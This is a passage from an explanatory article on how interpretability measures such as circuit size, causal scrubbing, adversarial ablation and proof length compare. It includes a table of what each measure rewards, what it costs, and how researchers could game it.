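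Later work has extended the method to other small networks, including in the proofs that Wu and colleagues used to settle the dispute over permutation networks. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock. Earlier explanations had not shown how the MLP did its part of the calculation. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the MLP's errors without checking every pair of inputs.

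A short proof can still be hard for a person to follow. A very short one can also establish a useless guarantee, such as an accuracy of at least 0%, so researchers have to report both the proof's length and how tight its guarantee is. The method also needs a precise definition of a correct answer, which exists for finding the largest number but not for most of what language models do.

### How the measures compare with circuit size

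| Measure | What it rewards | What it costs | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | Few nodes or edges at a target loss | Hundreds of automated pruning runs per task | Search for a small circuit that the intact model does not use |
| Causal scrubbing | Labels that predict which swaps are harmless | A complete written explanation and many runs | Use labels so detailed that they permit few swaps |
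| Binarisation | Nodes that give yes-or-no answers | Little, once a circuit exists | Split one quantity across many nodes |
| Random or adversarial ablation | Circuits that work whichever other parts are present | Many runs, or a search for the worst case | Keep extra parts, or weaken the adversary |
| Rules for single weights | Weights that matter in easily described places | About 100 written rules per weight, all tested | Use many simple weights that combine in obscure ways |
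| Neuron descriptions | Neurons whose strong activations fit a short description | Automated experiments on every neuron | Write broad descriptions and test them on easy text |
| Proof length | Explanations that replace exhaustive checking | Expert work on each kind of network | Prove a weak guarantee |

Circuit size is the only measure in the table that rewards leaving components out regardless of what they mean. Causal scrubbing and adversarial ablation have the opposite weakness, because the easiest way to pass them is to include everything. A circuit consisting of the whole model passes any adversarial ablation, and a list of what each node does on every text passes any causal scrubbing test. These tests therefore need a size limit, and circuit size is more informative when the circuit has passed one of them. For "The princess lost", the 150 subcomponents that passed adversarial ablation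 are a better estimate of how much a person would have to explain than the six that were sufficient without an adversary.

Any of these measures could also become less reliable once researchers train models to score well on it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest training models to have a larger share of interpretable weights. That share could rise because the model learned a simpler algorithm, or because it spread a complicated one over more weights, each of which matters only at one recognisable kind of token.
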